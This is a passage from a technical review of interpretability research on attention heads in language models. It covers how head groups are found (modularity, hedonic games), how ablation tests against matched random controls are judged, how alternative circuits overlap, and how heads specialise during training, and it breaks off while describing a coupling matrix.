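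The groups also depend on the input text. For the same model, partitions from synthetic and natural text had an adjusted Rand index of only 0.00 to 0.15, so at best a group describes how heads behave on one kind of input.

### Hedonic games

Modularity and normalised cut score a partition as a whole. A hedonic game, a model from economics, instead uses the preferences of individual players. Each player i has a utility uᵢ(S) for every group S it could belong to. A set of players blocks a partition if they would all have higher utility by leaving their current groups to form a new one together. A partition is core stable if no set blocks it.

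Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues (2025), in *Hedonic Neurons*, applied this to MLP neurons in three language models that they had fine-tuned to rank documents. A neuron's utility is its average score with its k best partners in the group, and ties go to the smaller group. In the two-triangle graph, with k = 2 and a missing partner counted as zero, each node in its own triangle has a utility of 1, the maximum. If a node at one end of the bridge moves to the other triangle, its utility and that of each of the two nodes it left fall to 0.5. All three would gain by reuniting, so they block the new partition. A single group of six also gives every node a utility of 1, but the triangles block it because they are smaller.

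Each of n players has 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible groups, too many to check. Chowdhury and colleagues used an algorithm called PAC-Top-Cover, which samples candidate groups and uses them to identify each neuron's best partners. It removes sets of neurons whose best partners are all within the set, then repeats the process with the rest. The goal is a partition that a randomly sampled group will block with a probability of at most ε, here 0.1. The guarantee requires a number of samples that grows as n² log(n/δ)/ε, where δ is the accepted chance of failure, also 0.1. For the 14,336 neurons in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B, this expression is about 24 billion, but the experiments drew 800,000 samples, so the guarantee probably doesn't cover these results.

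On new data, removing a single group found by the hedonic method lowered a ranking score (on a scale of 0 to 1) by 0.14 to 0.17. Removing a group found by either of two standard clustering methods lowered it by 0.03 to 0.04. But the standard methods grouped neurons by their average activations, while the hedonic method used scores from pairwise ablation. When the hedonic method used a score based on weights and correlations instead, the drop was only 0.09 to 0.10, so much of its advantage may come from the ablation scores. Testing the hedonic method itself would require running standard clustering on the same ablation scores.

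The ablation score also seems to have the wrong sign. Chowdhury and colleagues interpret positive values as synergy, but the formula as printed,

−(ℓ without both − ℓ without i − ℓ without j + ℓ),

where ℓ is the model's output score, is the Harsanyi dividend with its sign reversed, so chains score below zero and substitutes above it. This may be a misprint. If the code uses the same formula, though, the groups may consist largely of substitutes, and removing all the substitutes at once would also cause a large drop.

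Chowdhury and colleagues name applying hedonic games to attention heads as future work, and nobody seems to have published such a study yet. Of the two closest studies, Bouchaffra assigns a value to each set of heads in a layer, but not a separate utility to each member. *Multi-Head Attention Is a Multi-Player Game* (2026) claims that heads form stable alliances during a special kind of fine-tuning, but it finds these groups by biclustering a matrix of interactions, which doesn't test whether any set of heads would block the partition. Heads would be easier to study than neurons in one respect, because GPT-2 small has only 144 of them. An experimenter could measure every pairwise ablation score directly and run Louvain or spectral clustering on the same scores for comparison.

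## Testing whether a group does a job

The heads in a community may not do anything together, so experimenters remove the whole group and compare the damage with that from removing random groups. A full test has five steps:

1. Name the expected damage in advance, for example that the model will stop copying repeated text. The intact model has to be good at the task, or it has nothing to lose.
2. Remove the group and measure how far the ability declines.
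3. Do the same with matched random controls, which have as many heads in each layer as the group but none of its members. Some layers matter more than others, so matching only the total number of heads can make an ordinary group look special.
4. Compare the results on several measures, such as loss, accuracy and the gap between two logits.
5. Measure the damage on unrelated text or tasks. A group whose removal harms everything equally is important to the model, but that doesn't show that it has a particular job.

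There are two common ways to make the comparison. The z-score is the group's effect minus the average control effect, divided by the standard deviation of the control effects. The rank p-value is

p = (b + 1)/(R + 1),

where R is the number of control sets and b is how many of them did at least as much damage as the group. It makes no assumption about the shape of the control distribution, but it can't fall below 1/(R + 1), so reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 controls. With five, the lowest possible value is 1/6, or about 0.17. A z-score has no such limit, but five controls give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Even if the effects follow a normal distribution, the true value could be nearly three times the estimate.

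### Copying in GPT-2 small

Wang tested the 30-head community in GPT-2 small that contains all five known induction heads. Ablating this community should make the model lose its ability to copy. Each test sequence has 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens, and the copying gain is the average loss on the first half minus the average loss on the second. In the intact model, the loss was 12.61 nats on the first half and 0.21 on the second, a gain of 12.40. After mean ablation of the community, the losses were 12.41 and 11.76, a gain of 0.65, so the model had almost entirely stopped copying.

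This removes 94.7% of the gain, while the loss for each of the five layer-matched control sets is at most 4.9%. The rank p-value is only 1/6, but the gap is so large that more controls would probably not change the conclusion.

Wang picked this community because it contains the induction heads, so some damage was to be expected. Removing parts of it shows what the other 25 heads contribute.

| Heads removed | Number | Gain destroyed | Controls, median | Controls, maximum |
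|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Remaining heads | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 36.1% |
| All except the induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 4.9% |

The 24 remaining heads fail the test on their own, because removing one of their control sets did much more damage than removing them. But removing them together with head 4.11 destroyed 72.9% of the gain, far more than the 15.4% expected from adding their separate effects. Some of the 24 can probably supply the previous-token information when 4.11 is missing. Wang does not report removing 4.11 together with 24 random heads from the same layers, a control needed to show that these 24 are special in this respect.

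Wang compares the 94.7% for the whole community with the sum for its three parts, 76.2%, and takes the excess as a sign of redundancy. If the community is split into only two parts, the induction heads and the other 25, the sum is 133.7% and the excess is negative. Both results make sense if head 4.11 and some of the 24 heads are substitutes, while the induction heads form a chain with the heads that feed them. The redundancy would then be mainly among the heads that feed the induction heads. The negative excess may also partly reflect a ceiling, because the model can't lose much more than 100% of its gain.

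Removing the community also raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51 nats, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.7. Some increase is expected, because ordinary text also contains repetition. It is hard to say how much of the increase is specific to this community without the same figure for the control sets.

### Groups that are too large and models that are too fragile

Wang repeated the test in five other models, each time using the community with the most induction heads. The control figures in this table are medians over five sets. The figure for GPT-2 small differs from the 1.9% above because Wang drew new controls.

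| Model | Community | Gain destroyed | Layer-matched controls | Size-matched controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 heads | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |

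The result replicates cleanly only in GPT-2 medium. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains more than half the heads in 17 layers, so there aren't enough other heads to build a layer-matched control. Wang made up the shortfall with 222 heads from the community itself, and removing these controls did almost as much damage as removing the whole community. Because of this overlap, they aren't evidence for or against the result. The size-matched controls contain no community heads, and removing them did little damage, which shows that removing 443 heads doesn't automatically stop copying. This is still a weak result, because it narrows down the heads responsible for copying only to 43% of the model's heads, and the controls weren't matched by layer.

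In GPT-Neo, ablating random sets of heads destroyed most of the copying gain too, so this test can't show that the community is involved in copying, though it may well be. Wang suggests that the model is unusually fragile because 43% of the variance in its residual stream lies along a single dimension, and treats the result as a caveat rather than as evidence.

Measuring the loss on both halves of the sequence helps distinguish damage to copying from general damage. In GPT-2 large, removing the community raised the loss on the first half, where there is nothing to copy, from 12.56 to 14.73 nats. It also raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, so much of the damage was general.

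### Xu's five tests

Xu applied a similar test, called closure, to communities found by clustering head activity. The test zero-ablates a community and five same-sized random sets of heads, then compares their effects on the loss, the accuracy and the logit of the correct token. Xu ran it on two ordinary (dense) models, OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B, and on the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE-1B-7B.

| Model and text | Heads | Change in loss | Controls (mean ± SD) | z, loss | z, accuracy | z, correct token's logit | Verdict |
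|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, synthetic | 5 | +1.853 | +0.60 ± 0.69 | +1.83 | −1.97 | −2.68 | pass |
| Pythia, synthetic | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 ± 0.60 | +2.05 | −1.16 | −2.06 | weak pass |
| OLMo, natural | 10 | +1.435 | −0.121 ± 0.043 | +36.4 | −50.6 | −50.9 | pass |
| Pythia, natural | 9 | +0.050 | −0.236 ± 0.146 | +1.95 | −9.9 | −52.5 | pass |
| OLMoE, natural (one routing type) | 22 | −0.647 | −0.075 ± 0.105 | −5.64 | −0.22 | −2.97 | fail |

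The z-score for the loss in the first row is (1.853 − 0.60)/0.69 ≈ 1.8, which is Xu's informal threshold. If the control effects are normally distributed, a random set would score at least this high about 9% of the time, allowing for the uncertainty in estimating the mean and standard deviation from five controls. Without assuming normality, the smallest p-value five controls can give is 1/6. The loss result alone is therefore suggestive at most.

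A more basic problem is that OLMo could barely do the task on this batch even before Xu removed any heads. It gave the correct continuation for 20 of 2,000 sequences (1%), and for five after the removal. Its loss was 9.47 nats, not much better than the 10.8 or so from guessing uniformly among its roughly 50,000 tokens. Even with hundreds of controls, the test could therefore show only that the five heads raise the correct token's probability, not that they carry out induction.

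The synthetic test on Pythia has a similar baseline loss, 9.92 nats, and its control sets overlap too much. Xu drew them from the same seven layers as the group. Those layers have 56 heads, 31 of them outside the group, so any two control sets of 25 heads must share at least 19. Sets that overlap this much tend to have similar effects, so the standard deviation of those effects is probably too small and the z-score of 2.05 too high.

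The evidence from natural text is better. Removing OLMo's ten heads reduced accuracy from 27.8% to 10.4%, while removing random heads slightly improved the loss. As Xu points out, the z-score of 36 exaggerates the strength of this result. The score is high largely because the controls' standard deviation was only 0.043, and the loss rose less than in the synthetic test. All ten heads are in the first two layers, but Xu describes the controls only as random sets of ten, apparently drawn from the whole model, so removing other heads from the first two layers might do similar damage. Xu also did not specify which ability the model should lose, so the result shows that the group matters for predicting text but not what it does.

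The Pythia result on natural text depends heavily on the measure. The logit of the correct token fell by 3.00 on average, with a z-score of −52.5, but the loss hardly changed. Xu's explanation is that later layers partly reconstruct the group's output, and Xu recommends the correct token's logit as the main measure. There is a simpler explanation. The loss is

log Σₜ exp(zₜ) − z_correct,

where zₜ is the logit of token t. If z_correct falls by 3.00 and the loss rises by only 0.05, the first term must have fallen by 2.95, so the correct token's strongest competitors fell by about as much. Nearly all of the striking drop is therefore a shift common to the likely tokens, which doesn't affect the prediction. The difference between the correct token's logit and those of its competitors would avoid this problem. The fall in accuracy, from 27.9% to 21.1%, is better evidence that the group does something.

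The OLMoE result is the clearest reason not to trust a clustering score. The group of 22 heads comes from the one set of similarly routed texts in which clustering had seemed to work, with an agreement 3.05 standard deviations above that for random splits. But removing the group lowered the loss by 0.647 nats on those texts and by 1.245 nats on the others, so the test gives no sign that the model needs these heads for texts of this type. The clustering statistic is also weak evidence about this particular group, because only two of its heads had a label.

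Accuracy barely changed in the OLMoE test. If a model is often wrong, making it less confident can improve the loss without improving its answers, and zero ablation may have done that here. Xu acknowledges that mean ablation might give a different result.

### Random sets can look like discoveries

Vision-language models answer questions about images. To find the heads that locate the relevant part of an image, researchers usually rank heads by how much they attend to that part. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, made 12 such rankings for Qwen3-VL-8B, varying the kind of question, the collection of images, and whether they measured attention from the question, the last token of the prompt, or the answer. They took the top 100 heads from each ranking, about 9% of the model's heads.

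The steering test forced each set's heads to attend to one of four pictures in a grid and measured how far the model's answer followed. The masking test stopped the heads from attending to the image and measured how much probability the correct answer lost. Each set had 20 layer-matched controls, and another 20 that also matched how much attention its heads pay to images.

None of the 12 discovered sets steered the model better than its layer-matched controls, with rank p-values from 0.14 to 1.00. The discovered sets scored between −0.30 and +0.17, while individual random sets scored between −0.34 and +0.84. A single random set is therefore nearly useless as a baseline, but Kadir and Sonntag note that earlier studies of "gaze heads" and "visual retrieval heads" each used just one. Four sets beat all their attention-matched controls, although those controls varied just as widely. The steering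 was also extremely strong, and a pilot suggested that several discovered sets might do better than random ones when the steering is weaker.

Masking gave a clearer separation. Seven of the 12 sets did more damage than all 20 layer-matched controls. The four sets found from the last token's attention didn't beat either type of control, even though their heads attend to the image as much as those in the successful sets.

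With 12 sets to test, one of them can easily beat its controls by luck. To account for this, the Holm correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. With 20 controls, even a set that beats them all gets a corrected p-value of 12/21 = 0.57, so no set could pass. Kadir and Sonntag therefore drew 250 controls for each of the two strongest sets. Both sets beat all 250, which gives a corrected p-value of 12/251 = 0.048. The other five sets that beat their 20 controls remain undecided because 20 controls are too few to confirm them.

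A small effect can still have a low p-value. In a second masking test with 100 controls per set, one of the last-token sets beat all 100 controls but scored only 0.004 out of a possible 0.716.

### Damage to other tasks

Kadir and Sonntag also found that masking a large or disruptive set of heads was not enough to produce the same result. Masking whole layers, or up to 400 random heads, scored at most 0.025, compared with 0.125 for their strongest set.

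Removing a group of components can harm a task more than removing random ones, even when the group is important for nearly everything the model does. Li and Subramani (2026, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*) used gradient-based scores to select the attention heads and MLPs most important for each of six tasks in five models. For most tasks, removing the selected components reduced accuracy more than removing random components matched in number and type but not in layer. But removing the components selected for a different task reduced accuracy about as much, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points for one selection method and 5.4 for another.

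Addition was an exception. Li and Subramani compared the components used for addition with those used for each other task and removed only the ones the other task didn't use. The model then lost 95% of its accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

The overlap is probably smaller for groups made up only of heads, because MLPs account for much of it. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components selected for all six tasks were MLPs. Even with heads, an experimenter can still usefully remove a group found for another task, as well as random sets. If removing the other task's group harms performance on the first task as much as removing the first group does, naming the first group after its task is misleading.

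### More than one group can pass

A group that passes every step may still not be the only set of components that can do the job. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for alternative IOI circuits in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They looked for small sets of edges, the connections from one component to another, that can do the task when every other edge is set to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. Both circuits scored the correct name above the other name in every test sentence. The circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges but share only 96, or 4.1% of the distinct edges across the two.

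This overlap is about twice what chance would produce, despite the penalty, although Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance. Two random sets of these sizes, drawn from the model's roughly 32,500 edges, would share about 46 edges. The circuits from twenty such searches had 11 edges in common, where random sets would be expected to share none, and circuits reduced to those 11 edges still got more than 90% of the sentences right. The alternatives therefore have more in common than the paper's conclusion suggests.

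The smallest circuit has three edges and gets 86.7% of the sentences right. It runs from the input to the first MLP, to the values of head 10.7, and then to the output. Head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers, so it probably succeeds here only because of zero ablation. Because its queries and keys receive no input, the head attends equally to every token so far. It lowers the score of each name it attends to, so the name that occurs twice is lowered most and the circuit correctly picks the other one. The intact model doesn't use the head this way, so a circuit that can do a task in isolation is not necessarily how the model does it.

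Chen and colleagues also argue that the alternative circuits, unlike backup heads, work side by side in normal operation, but their results make this doubtful. When they removed the first circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, about the level of guessing, even though 93% of the second circuit's edges and most of the rest of the model remained. If the second circuit worked independently, accuracy should have stayed high.

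Circuits overlapped more when the search was stricter. With one search method, the least similar pair shared 6.4% of their edges when a circuit only had to choose the right name, but 34% when it had to reproduce the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Overlap also depended on the type of ablation. With another method, circuits from repeated searches shared 29% of their combined edges when the values on removed edges were replaced with values from an altered input, but only 4% when they were replaced with zero.

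Other studies also report that results depend on the type of ablation and the prompts. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that zero ablation and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same MLP neurons. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that a circuit identified on one variant of a task accounted for the model's behaviour on another variant in fewer than half of the pairs tested. A group of heads that passes with one type of ablation and one set of prompts should therefore be retested with a different ablation and reworded prompts.

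## Tracing when specialisation and coupling arise in training

Tests on a fully trained model can't show whether a coupling arose before, together with or after the ability it is supposed to explain. To find out, researchers repeat the tests on checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights that developers save during training. Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE have public checkpoints.

### What to plot

A head keeps its place in the network throughout training, so an experimenter can compare head 4.11 at one checkpoint directly with head 4.11 at the next. Four curves are useful, plotted against the number of training tokens on a logarithmic scale because much of the change happens early:

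- each head's score on a template, such as the previous-token or induction template
- the coupling of each pair, with a null distribution for the same checkpoint
- the damage from ablating a head or group, next to the damage from matched random controls, in the original units as well as z-scores
- the intact model's performance on the test task

Comparisons between models need to count tokens rather than steps, because models differ in how many tokens they process per step. Pythia had seen about 2 billion tokens by step 1,000, while OLMoE had seen 20 billion by step 5,000, twice as many per step. Mean ablation also requires recomputing the average outputs at every checkpoint.

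Tracing back only the heads that are specialised at the end of training misses any that specialised earlier and then lost that specialisation. It helps to also pick some heads at an early checkpoint and follow them forwards. The same curves can be plotted for fine-tuning, including fine-tuning with a penalty meant to change the coupling between heads.

When Wang measured coupling in Pythia-2.8B, the public checkpoint files for steps 0 and 16,000 turned out to contain the final weights, so it is worth checking that each earlier checkpoint differs from the final model.

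### Coupling comes before avoidance

Wang calculated the weight-based coupling coefficient at several checkpoints of two Pythia models. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of head pairs that score at least two standard deviations above the average for randomly oriented heads, followed by the percentage that score at least two standard deviations below it (the avoidant pairs).

| Model and step | Through keys | Through queries | Through values |
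|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m, 0 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 |
| Pythia-160m, 1,000 | 61 / 0 | 73 / 0 | 15 / 7 |
| Pythia-160m, 4,000 | 48 / 17 | 66 / 8 | 22 / 45 |
| Pythia-160m, 143,000 (final) | 50 / 27 | 65 / 16 | 21 / 63 |
| Pythia-2.8B, 1,000 | 79 / 0 | 84 / 0 | 56 / 0 |
| Pythia-2.8B, 4,000 | 80 / 2 | 85 / 1 | 46 / 9 |
| Pythia-2.8B, 143,000 (final) | 55 / 14 | 52 / 12 | 27 / 50 |

Before training, the scores are at the level expected by chance. By step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, 61–84% of pairs of heads score above chance through keys and queries. Avoidance through keys and queries appears only between steps 1,000 and 4,000. Wang concludes that this is true of all avoidance, but in the smaller model 7% of pairs already avoid each other through values at step 1,000, more than the 2% expected by chance.

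The early rise may occur because most heads begin to read from and write to the same few directions of the residual stream, which would make nearly every pair score above the level for random orientations. It probably doesn't reflect many separate connections. Very few pairs have low scores at step 1,000, which supports this explanation because it suggests that the whole distribution has shifted upwards.

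Coupling seems to become more selective later in training. In Pythia-2.8B, the share of head pairs coupled above chance through keys fell from 79% at step 1,000 to 55% at the end, while the median z-score of those pairs rose from 5 to 9. To find when a particular connection forms, such as the one from a previous-token head to an induction head, an experimenter would need to compare that pair with other pairs at the same checkpoint, as Wang did for the fully trained GPT-2 small.

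The checkpoints are also far apart. Avoidance through values in Pythia-2.8B grew from 9% to 50% between steps 4,000 and 128,000, but the figures don't show when most of that growth occurred, or when in the first 1,000 steps coupling began. The scores are also computed only from weights, so they show when channels between heads formed, which may not be when the model started to depend on them.

### When heads start to matter

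Xu compared the development of attention patterns with ablation damage in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE-1B-7B. The experiments used heads that Xu had classified in the finished models, mostly first-token heads, which attend to the start of the text. At earlier checkpoints, Xu measured two properties of these heads:

- Selectivity is the ratio behind Xu's head labels: attention to the expected target divided by attention to a random position, with a threshold of 30.
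- The participation ratio measures how many directions a head's output varies in across texts. The usual formula is (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances along the output's principal directions. It is 1 if all the variation is along one direction and k if it is spread equally over k directions.

Xu then applied the closure test, again with five random control sets. Damage gives a positive z-score for the loss and a negative one for accuracy.

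| Model | Tokens seen (billions) | Heads | Selectivity | Participation ratio | z, loss | z, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.5 | first-token | 1.0 | 10.5 | −1.8 | +0.9 |
| Pythia | 1 | previous-token | 74 | 32 | −5.4 | +1.4 |
| Pythia | 2 | first-token | 3.1 | 12.2 | +2.6 | −1.9 |
| Pythia | 6 | first-token | 8.7 | 39.7 | +3.5 | −8.0 |
| OLMo | 2 | first-token | 0.6 | 11.4 | +0.4 | −6.1 |
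| OLMoE | 20 | first-token | 4.6 | 54.5 | +2.4 | −8.4 |
| OLMoE | 419 | first-token | 29.6 | 37.9 | −0.1 | −6.1 |
| OLMoE | 838 | first-token | 187 | 31.7 | −0.1 | −5.8 |

After 2 billion tokens of training, the OLMo heads that later became first-token heads attended less to the first token than to a random position, yet removing them lowered accuracy more than removing random heads did. Xu describes this as function without form. Pythia's previous-token heads, by contrast, had a clear attention pattern after 1 billion tokens, but removing them didn't reduce accuracy and improved the loss.

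Both results show that a head's attention pattern is a poor guide to when the head starts to matter. The participation ratio is no better. For Pythia's first-token heads, it was nearly the same after 0.5 billion tokens of training as after 2 billion, yet removing those heads did no unusual damage at the earlier point and some at the later one.

It is less clear that the OLMo heads already had their later function. The test measures general prediction, and whatever these heads contributed at 2 billion tokens can't have come from attending mainly to the first token, so they may have had a different function then. Repeating Xu's zero ablation as a mean ablation would show whether prediction depended on more than the heads' average output, and ablating the heads on several kinds of text would show whether their function changed.

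The example of a pattern without function comes from a single test of one class of heads in one model. The result may arise because a previous-token head has little use until a later head, such as an induction head, reads its output. One could test this by plotting the coupling between the two heads and the damage from removing the previous-token head at the same checkpoints. Xu does not identify the cause or claim to give a general account of how heads develop.

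In OLMoE, selectivity rose sixfold between 419 and 838 billion tokens while the z-score for accuracy hardly moved. Xu takes this to mean that the pattern sharpened in heads that already mattered. That is plausible, but a steady z-score doesn't mean the damage stayed the same. And at both checkpoints, removing these heads raised the loss no more than removing random heads did.

### From memorising phrases to supporting later heads

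An earlier study, *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (George Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024), followed heads that did change function during training. It used a two-layer transformer with eight heads per layer and no MLPs. The model first learned which tokens tend to follow each other, then longer phrases. Previous-token heads formed next, followed by induction heads.

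The local learning coefficient measures how complex a model is near its current weights w*, based on how much the loss rises when the weights move. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ(E[ℓ(w)] − ℓ(w*)),

where ℓ is the average loss on n texts, β is a constant, and E is an average over nearby weights w. The sampling of w favours weights that give a low loss and stay close to w*. If many changes leave the loss as it was, the coefficient is low. In the simplest case, where the loss rises quadratically in k independent directions and is flat in all others, the theoretical value is k/2.

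The refined versions apply this measure to part of a model or to particular data. To estimate the weight-refined coefficient, Wang and colleagues vary only one head's weights. For the data-refined coefficient, they measure the loss on a different kind of text, such as computer code. They acknowledge that the estimate assumes the weights are at a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely during training. They trust the order of the heads' values more than the values themselves.

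The heads' curves started out similar and then diverged. When the team clustered the curves by shape, the clusters matched the classes they had found separately by ablation, such as previous-token and induction heads. In the second layer, heads with higher values had memorised more phrases, while induction heads had low values. The two induction heads ended with nearly the same weight-refined value, but one scored higher on code and had formed several thousand steps later. This difference was visible in the development curves but would not have been visible from a single value for the finished model.

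The most relevant finding for coupling is that some first-layer heads that memorise common sequences of tokens, which the team calls multigrams, changed roles during training. At step 8,500, head 0.7 helped complete words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions". By step 50,000, ablating it mainly affected text with brackets, which also depended on head 1.5 in the second layer. The job of predicting some phrases also moved from one layer to the other. For example, head 0.0 initially predicted "ago" after "years", and head 1.0 later took over.

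To see when the first-layer heads lost their information about simple phrases, the team measured data-refined coefficients on text generated by a one-layer model, which can learn only such phrases. The coefficients for this text began to fall relative to those for ordinary text while the previous-token heads were forming. This suggested that the first-layer heads were losing this information as they began to support the second layer.

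Path patching supported this explanation. Replacing the output of the first-layer multigram heads with its average, only in the input of head 1.5, increased the loss on nested brackets from about the time of the predicted change. On brackets without nesting, the effect was small by the end of training. Head 1.5 thus seems to rely on the first-layer heads mainly for the harder task. At a similar time, the first-layer multigram heads became more strongly coupled to the second-layer multigram heads through keys, while their coupling to the induction heads fell.

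Coupling measured from the weights, ablation damage and changes in the heads' functions all indicate the same transition, which is stronger evidence than any one of them alone. However, the model has only 16 heads, and in larger models MLPs probably store many of the common phrases, so heads there may not go through the same change. The study shows that a head's final label can be wrong for an earlier checkpoint, which makes a change of function a plausible explanation for Xu's result in OLMo.

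### Why heads start alike and split off later

Theoretical models can show why heads might specialise one after another. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) studies a task in which each token depends on groups of earlier positions. In the main example, the last 12 positions form three groups of four, and the most recent group influences the next token most. A one-layer transformer with three heads can solve the task by assigning one head to each group.

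All three heads first attended to the most important group, in what the team calls the competitive phase. In the cooperative phase that followed, one head moved to the second group and later another moved to the third. The team confirmed these stages by training separate models with access to only the last 4, 8 or 12 positions. The full model's predictions first approached those of the 4-position model, then the 8-position model and finally the 12-position model.

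In a variation where the three groups were equally important, the model learned one pattern first and the other two together. In another, where the heads started out identical, they stayed identical and learned only the first pattern. Heads therefore need a small initial difference to separate, and differences in importance make the stages more distinct.

To prove results about these stages, Yüksel and colleagues simplified the task. Head k has a vector sₖ of attention weights over positions and a matrix Vₖ that sets what it writes. The h heads together predict Σₖ VₖXsₖ, where X contains the input tokens. The target has the same form, with patterns of strength m₁ > m₂ > … > mₕ. The proof assumes that

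- tokens at different positions are uncorrelated
- each pattern uses one position, and the matrices for different patterns are orthogonal
- attention depends only on position, not on the tokens
- training minimises the squared error with infinitely small steps and unlimited data

If the heads start out identical and no other pattern initially has an advantage over the strongest one, every head ends up attending to the strongest pattern's position and supplying 1/h of that pattern's contribution. If the heads differ at the start by at most a small amount ε, they stay close to the path identical heads would follow for a time proportional to log(1/ε), so heads that start more similar stay together longer. At the end of that time, they differ by at most √ε.

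During the split, when one head starts to learn the second pattern while still attending partly to the first position, it adds an unwanted term to the prediction. The other heads learn to compensate by writing the opposite. This compensation disappears as the head's attention moves away from the first position. The team found the same opposing outputs in a simplified transformer trained on the original task. Although these heads are in the same layer, they become coupled in training because they share a loss.

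The theorem that the head reaches the second pattern requires stronger assumptions. The head must already lean towards that pattern, keep some attention on positions outside the first two patterns, and never return to the first position. The proof also assumes that the other heads adjust instantly. It therefore explains where the head goes once it has started to leave, but not which head leaves or exactly when.

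The simplified model also predicts that ablating j of the h heads in the competitive phase raises the loss by ½m₁²(j/h)². Removing two heads therefore does four times the damage of removing one, or twice the sum of the two single damages. The heads look like substitutes on this measure, although their outputs simply add up and no head takes over from another. Once every head has its own pattern, the joint damage equals the sum of the single damages. If the joint damage starts well above that sum and the excess shrinks during training, this could therefore be a sign that the heads are splitting up, but the experimenter should check whether the excess also shrinks when measured on the heads' outputs rather than the loss.

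How far this applies to language models is uncertain. The competitive and cooperative phases also appeared with other optimisers, overlapping groups and additional heads, but always on this synthetic task. In language models, heads attend to positions partly based on content, and several layers develop at once. The similar early curves in the 2024 study fit the theory, but two heads can be equally complex without attending to the same tokens. A more direct test would plot the similarity of heads' attention patterns within each layer during training. If the theory holds, similarity should rise early and then fall.

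### Exact learning dynamics for softmax heads

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* analyses a task that depends on content instead of position. Each input contains L tokens, each a vector of D random numbers. One token, at a random position, also contains a hidden signal, and the model has to return that token. The signal is a weighted sum of a few fixed directions, with weights that vary between inputs.

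Each head has one trainable vector kₕ. The head takes the dot product of kₕ with every token, turns these scores into attention weights with a softmax, and outputs the weighted average of the tokens. The model then averages the heads' outputs equally. Since the heads copy tokens unchanged, training can improve the result only by changing where they attend.

The analysis assumes that D is very large while the numbers of tokens, heads and signal directions stay fixed, that learning steps are small, and that every step uses new data. Training then depends only on how well each head's vector aligns with each signal direction, and on the parts of these vectors outside the signal directions. A small set of equations therefore describes the whole course of training, even though the heads have thousands of parameters.

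The equations predict two phases. All heads first align with the average signal, in a training time that doesn't grow with D. They remain nearly identical until they begin to align with directions that average to zero, which takes a time proportional to log D. This time is logarithmic because a random vector's initial alignment with any given direction is only about 1/√D. If this alignment grows as e^(cτ), where τ is training time and c is a constant, it reaches a fixed size at about τ = ln D/(2c). Increasing D from 10,000 to 1 million would therefore make this time about 50% longer.

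In one simulation with D = 10,000 and two heads, the first signal direction was constant and the second changed sign at random between inputs. The heads began to align with the constant direction by τ ≈ 1, but separated along the second only at τ ≈ 10. The equations matched the simulation closely, but only when they started from that run's initial alignments. Without these values, they can't predict the exact time of the split, which depends on small random differences.

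The proof for the second phase also requires a weak average signal and small initial weights, although simulations suggest that the same phases occur without these conditions. The paper reports similar behaviour when the signals come from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. Language models differ more from the theory, because their queries depend on the text and their heads learn what to write as well as where to attend. The agreement with Yüksel and colleagues is therefore mainly evidence about the general mechanism. In both models, identical heads can't separate, and heads learn the easiest shared signal before small differences between them grow.

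### How much data specialisation requires

In the softmax model, learning the average signal takes more than about D examples, and specialisation takes more than about D log D. These requirements are known only up to constant factors, so they don't predict how many tokens a real model needs before its heads specialise. Training uses each example once, so the results also can't separate the effect of more distinct data from that of longer training.

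Yüksel and colleagues could separate the two because they trained on datasets of fixed size. When the size fell below certain thresholds, the model went through fewer stages before reaching its best result on new data. With 600 training sequences, it attended mainly to the two most important groups and gave the third very little weight. This was still true after the model started to overfit, so more training on the same data didn't produce the missing specialisation.

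If the same is true of language models, a head for a rare pattern might never form when the training data contain too few examples of that pattern, even if the model has spare heads. Checkpoints from a single training run can't test this, because the amount of data and the training time increase together. A test would require training several copies of the same model for the same number of steps on datasets of different sizes, then plotting the four curves for each.

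## Judging the claim that fine-tuning makes heads form coalitions

Kushal Chakrabarti and Nirmal Balachundar make the most explicit claim that attention heads form coalitions. In *Multi-Head Attention Is a Multi-Player Game*, published in February 2026, they argue that ordinary training leaves heads in an inefficient state and that this makes models hallucinate, or present false statements as fact. They report that after fine-tuning with two extra penalties, the heads form coalitions and the model hallucinates less. Their argument combines a coupling measure, a theorem, a training method, benchmark scores and a clustering result. The benchmark gains could be real even if the heads don't form coalitions.

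### The interaction matrix

The coupling measure is a matrix G with one entry for each pair of heads in a layer. Each entry is the product of two scores. Write Wᵢ for the output matrix W_O of head i. The weight coupling of two heads is the cosine similarity of their output matrices,

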